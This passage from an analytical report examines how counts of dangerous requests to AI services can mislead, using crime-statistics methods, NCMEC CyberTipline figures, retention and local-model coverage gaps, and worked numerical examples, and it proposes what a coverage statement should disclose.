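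Brame, Turner and Paternoster (2012), in *Surveying Residential Burglaries*, applied the method to the ten largest cities in North Carolina. Police in Asheville recorded 545 home burglaries in 2009 and 457 in 2010, a fall of 16%. Based on national surveys of victims, they assumed that between 50% and 60% of burglaries reach the police. With a small correction for burglaries that the police file under a more serious crime, this assumption puts the true number between 913 and 1,101 in 2009 and between 765 and 923 in 2010. These ranges overlap slightly, so burglaries may not have fallen at all. The ranges for the two years overlapped in all ten cities.

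The arithmetic behind this also applies to demand counts:

true change = recorded change × (old coverage ÷ new coverage)

If coverage can be anywhere from 50% to 60% in either year, the recorded count has to fall by more than about 17% to prove that the total fell. In the invented AI example, coverage could be anywhere from 12% to 97%. If that range applied in both years, the recorded count would have to grow more than eightfold to prove that the total had risen.

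The share of incidents that get recorded can change within a few years. According to survey figures that Brame and colleagues cite, victims reported 71.2% of robberies to the police in 2002 but only 52.4% in 2005. If the number of robberies had stayed the same, police records would have shown a 26% fall.

*Surveying Residential Burglaries* assumes that police records contain no false reports. *Partial Identification of the Dark Figure of Crime*, a 2024 study of England and Wales, also considers errors in the surveys, where people may forget a crime or report one that did not happen. It puts the unrecorded share of crime between 0% and 77.4% under some assumptions, and between 35.1% and 41.1% under others. The study's preferred range, 31% to 51%, allows for errors in a quarter of the answers but assumes that nobody reports a crime that did not happen.

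A range like this would be harder to estimate for demands on AI safeguards. Crime researchers can ask a random sample of households whether they were burgled and whether they called the police. When a model refuses a dangerous request, there is no victim to ask, and the person who made the request has little reason to admit it. Researchers could more easily survey people about how often they use local models, which would narrow the estimate of use but leave the demand rate unknown.

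### Two false trends

Suppose 50,000 of the 200,000 recorded demands in the example come from people who then switch to local models that still refuse such requests. They make the same requests as before, so the true total does not change. The recorded count falls 25%, to 150,000, and a reader may conclude that misuse is declining.

Dividing the count by logged use does not correct this. If these people made one million requests in all, logged use falls only from 1,000 million to 999 million, but the recorded rate falls from 200 to about 150 per million. A provider that bans abusive users might cause this drop and then take the lower rate as evidence that its bans are working.

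A count can also rise without any change in behaviour. Suppose instead that a provider starts to keep and report records for 300 million previously uncounted requests, with 100 demands per million. That adds 30,000 demands, so the count rises by 15% to 230,000. But the rate falls by about 12%, from 200 to 177 per million, because the new traffic has proportionally fewer demands than the old. Readers could mistake the higher count for a growing threat, or the lower rate for an improvement. Anthropic's retention rule of June 2026 could have had a smaller effect of this kind, since it let Anthropic link requests it would otherwise have judged one at a time.

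The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, a fall of 43%. Part of this came from a new rule that let companies bundle related reports into one. According to Souras, NCMEC adjusted the 2024 figure to undo the bundling and arrived at 29.2 million incidents. About 8.7 million of the fall was therefore a change in counting, and the other 7 million was a real drop in what companies reported.

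The drop still did not mean there was less abuse. NZ Herald reported that Facebook accounted for the biggest drop, and that NCMEC told a US Senate committee the "likeliest factor" was Facebook's introduction of end-to-end encryption, which prevents the company from reading messages. NCMEC wrote that reports had fallen "Not because the crimes have stopped". NCMEC could spot the problem partly because it knew which company's numbers had changed. An industry-wide AI count that combined companies' figures through secure aggregation would hide that information.

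In 2024 the REPORT Act began to require companies to report child sex trafficking as well as CSAM. Companies' reports of child sex trafficking rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes the increase to the new requirement and considers the new figures a more realistic picture of a crime that was already happening.

### Who uses services that keep no records

The simplest way to fill the gaps is to assume that unrecorded use is like recorded use. In the example, applying the recorded rate of 200 demands per million requests to all 1,500 to 2,000 million requests gives a total of 300,000 to 400,000 demands. This range is narrow only because of the assumption.

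AI services that keep no records probably don't receive malicious requests at the same rate as services that do, because people and companies choose them for reasons connected to how they plan to use them. Employees of the banks, hospitals and law firms that choose zero data retention (ZDR) use AI under their employer's supervision, so they may make fewer malicious requests than the public does.

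Safety testers also use ZDR. Anthropic (2026) states in its Transparency Hub that external evaluations of its models use zero data retention settings when eligible, to prevent anyone from storing the content. Testers send dangerous prompts on purpose, sometimes in large numbers. If they sent a million prompts and half were dangerous, they would add 500,000 demands to the example, more than twice what all the logged services record. These demands are real but don't indicate a threat, so a count should list them separately or leave them out.

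Local models attract hobbyists and people who like privacy, but also offenders who want to avoid moderation or a ban. Offline use therefore probably accounts for a disproportionate share of serious misuse, though no source gives a rate for it.

Crime statistics may contain a similar pattern. Brame and colleagues cite research suggesting that in neighbourhoods where residents regard the police as unhelpful or illegitimate, people are both less willing to report crimes and more likely to break the law. Police records would then be least complete where crime is most common, and scaling them up by an average reporting rate would understate the differences between neighbourhoods.

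Sorting use into finer groups can reduce the error. A provider could estimate demands at banks with zero data retention (ZDR) from its records of banks that allow logging, which is better than using records from its consumer chatbot. Banks that insist on ZDR may still differ from those that don't, so the estimate should be reported as a range. For local models, the closest comparison is with users of the same model at a commercial host, but they are a poor match.

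### Whether a stable group of services can show a trend

A supporter of demand counts could reply that measuring a trend does not require a complete total. If the same group of services, which researchers call a fixed panel, records half of the demands it receives every year, a doubling in the count still means that demands on the group have doubled, because the recorded share has not changed.

The burglary study partly supports this reply. Brame and colleagues repeated their analysis assuming that victims reported 52% of burglaries in 2009 and that this share changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points in 2010. Under those assumptions, burglary rates clearly fell in four cities, including Asheville, where the fall was between 14% and 27%. The results for the other six cities were less clear. In Charlotte, for example, the recorded rate fell by 7.7%, but the true rate could have fallen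 by as much as 13.8% or risen by as much as 0.1%.

Brame and colleagues chose the 1.5-point figure because it was the median year-to-year change in national reporting. This is a weakness, because reporting moved by more than that in about half of all years. A panel of AI services should therefore measure how much its coverage changes rather than assume it is stable.

Suppose a panel records 200 demands per million requests in one year and 218 in the next, a rise of 9%. If tests show that its classifiers caught between 80% and 85% of demands in both years, the true rate rose by between 3% and 16%. If the tests can only narrow the share caught to between 70% and 90%, the change could be anything from a 15% fall to a 40% rise. When a service updates its classifier, it can run the old and new versions side by side for a month. If the new one flags 20% more requests in the same traffic, readers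 can allow for that jump.

Use can also shift between services in the panel. Suppose service A receives 400 demands per million requests and service B receives 100, and each handles 100 million requests. Their combined rate is 250 per million. If B then grows to 300 million requests, the combined rate falls to 175, a drop of 30%, although neither service's users have changed their behaviour. Economists avoid this problem in price indexes by keeping the weights fixed. A panel could do the same by giving A and B equal weight every year, which would keep the figure at 250.

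A large member can dominate a panel. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* shows that just over 300 companies submitted reports that year and that five of them supplied more than 75% of the reports. Trout and colleagues' method of removing one series at a time would work here too. If the trend disappears when the largest company is removed, it may reflect that company rather than the industry.

None of these corrections accounts for displacement. If 50,000 demands move to local models, the panel correctly shows a 25% fall on its own services, but it doesn't measure what people do elsewhere. Unlike a single provider, a panel still counts people who switch between its members. If OpenAI bans someone who then opens an account with Anthropic, OpenAI's figure falls, but the panel's may not.

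Trout and colleagues made one comparison that comes close to a single provider's rate. OpenAI's moderation figures rose 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, while daily ChatGPT messages rose 5.8-fold, so moderation per message fell by about 12%. They note that spending more on detection can increase the number of violations found even if users behave better. The moderation figures include European notices and American CSAM reports, while the message count is worldwide, so a shift in where users live could change the ratio too.

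| Measure | What it can answer | What can change it when people's requests don't |
|---|---|---|
| Industry total | Roughly how many demands occur, within wide bounds | Companies joining or leaving, new logging or retention rules, moves to unrecorded services |
| Fixed-panel rate | Whether demands per request are rising on the same services | Classifier updates, shifts in use between members, users leaving the panel |
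| Single provider's rate | Whether demands per request are rising at that provider | Classifier updates, new products, users switching to competitors |

The fixed-panel rate is the best of these for spotting a change early. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) warns that such indicators are too specific to each facility for benchmarking, but the fixed-panel rate partly avoids this problem because it compares each service mainly with its own past. The industry total is the only one meant to include disconnected use, but in the example its range is so wide that it would show only an enormous change.

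### What a coverage statement should disclose

Whoever publishes a demand count should publish a coverage statement with it, so that readers can judge what a change means. It should include:

- the services in the count, how many requests they handled, and which deployment types are missing
- whether one unit is a request, an account or a campaign, and whether the count includes safety tests
- the detection and false alarm rates for each category, and how the companies measured them
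- the dates of changes to classifiers, retention terms, legal duties or membership
- the share that comes from the largest company, and the trend without it
- which companies found no demands and which did not report
- a range for the true total, and the assumptions behind it

NCMEC already does some of this. It gives its AI figures with and without Amazon, explains the effect of the REPORT Act, and names companies whose reports often lacked the information needed to locate an offence. Amazon and X.AI were on the 2025 list, and NCMEC has since seen significant improvements from both. Naming them may have helped, though Amazon had also received months of bad press.

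The statement can only be as good as the information companies provide. When Pfefferkorn asked for a clearer reporting form, NCMEC replied that it was working on one, but that companies largely decide what to put in it. Amazon's reports had not included the files in question. Pfefferkorn points out in the letter that Amazon could have prevented the confusion by sending a few sentences about its training data scans when they began.

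In the invented example where a provider begins to record another 300 million requests, this note might be enough: "Recorded demands rose from 200,000 to 230,000 because we began recording more traffic. The number did not change on services we recorded in both years."
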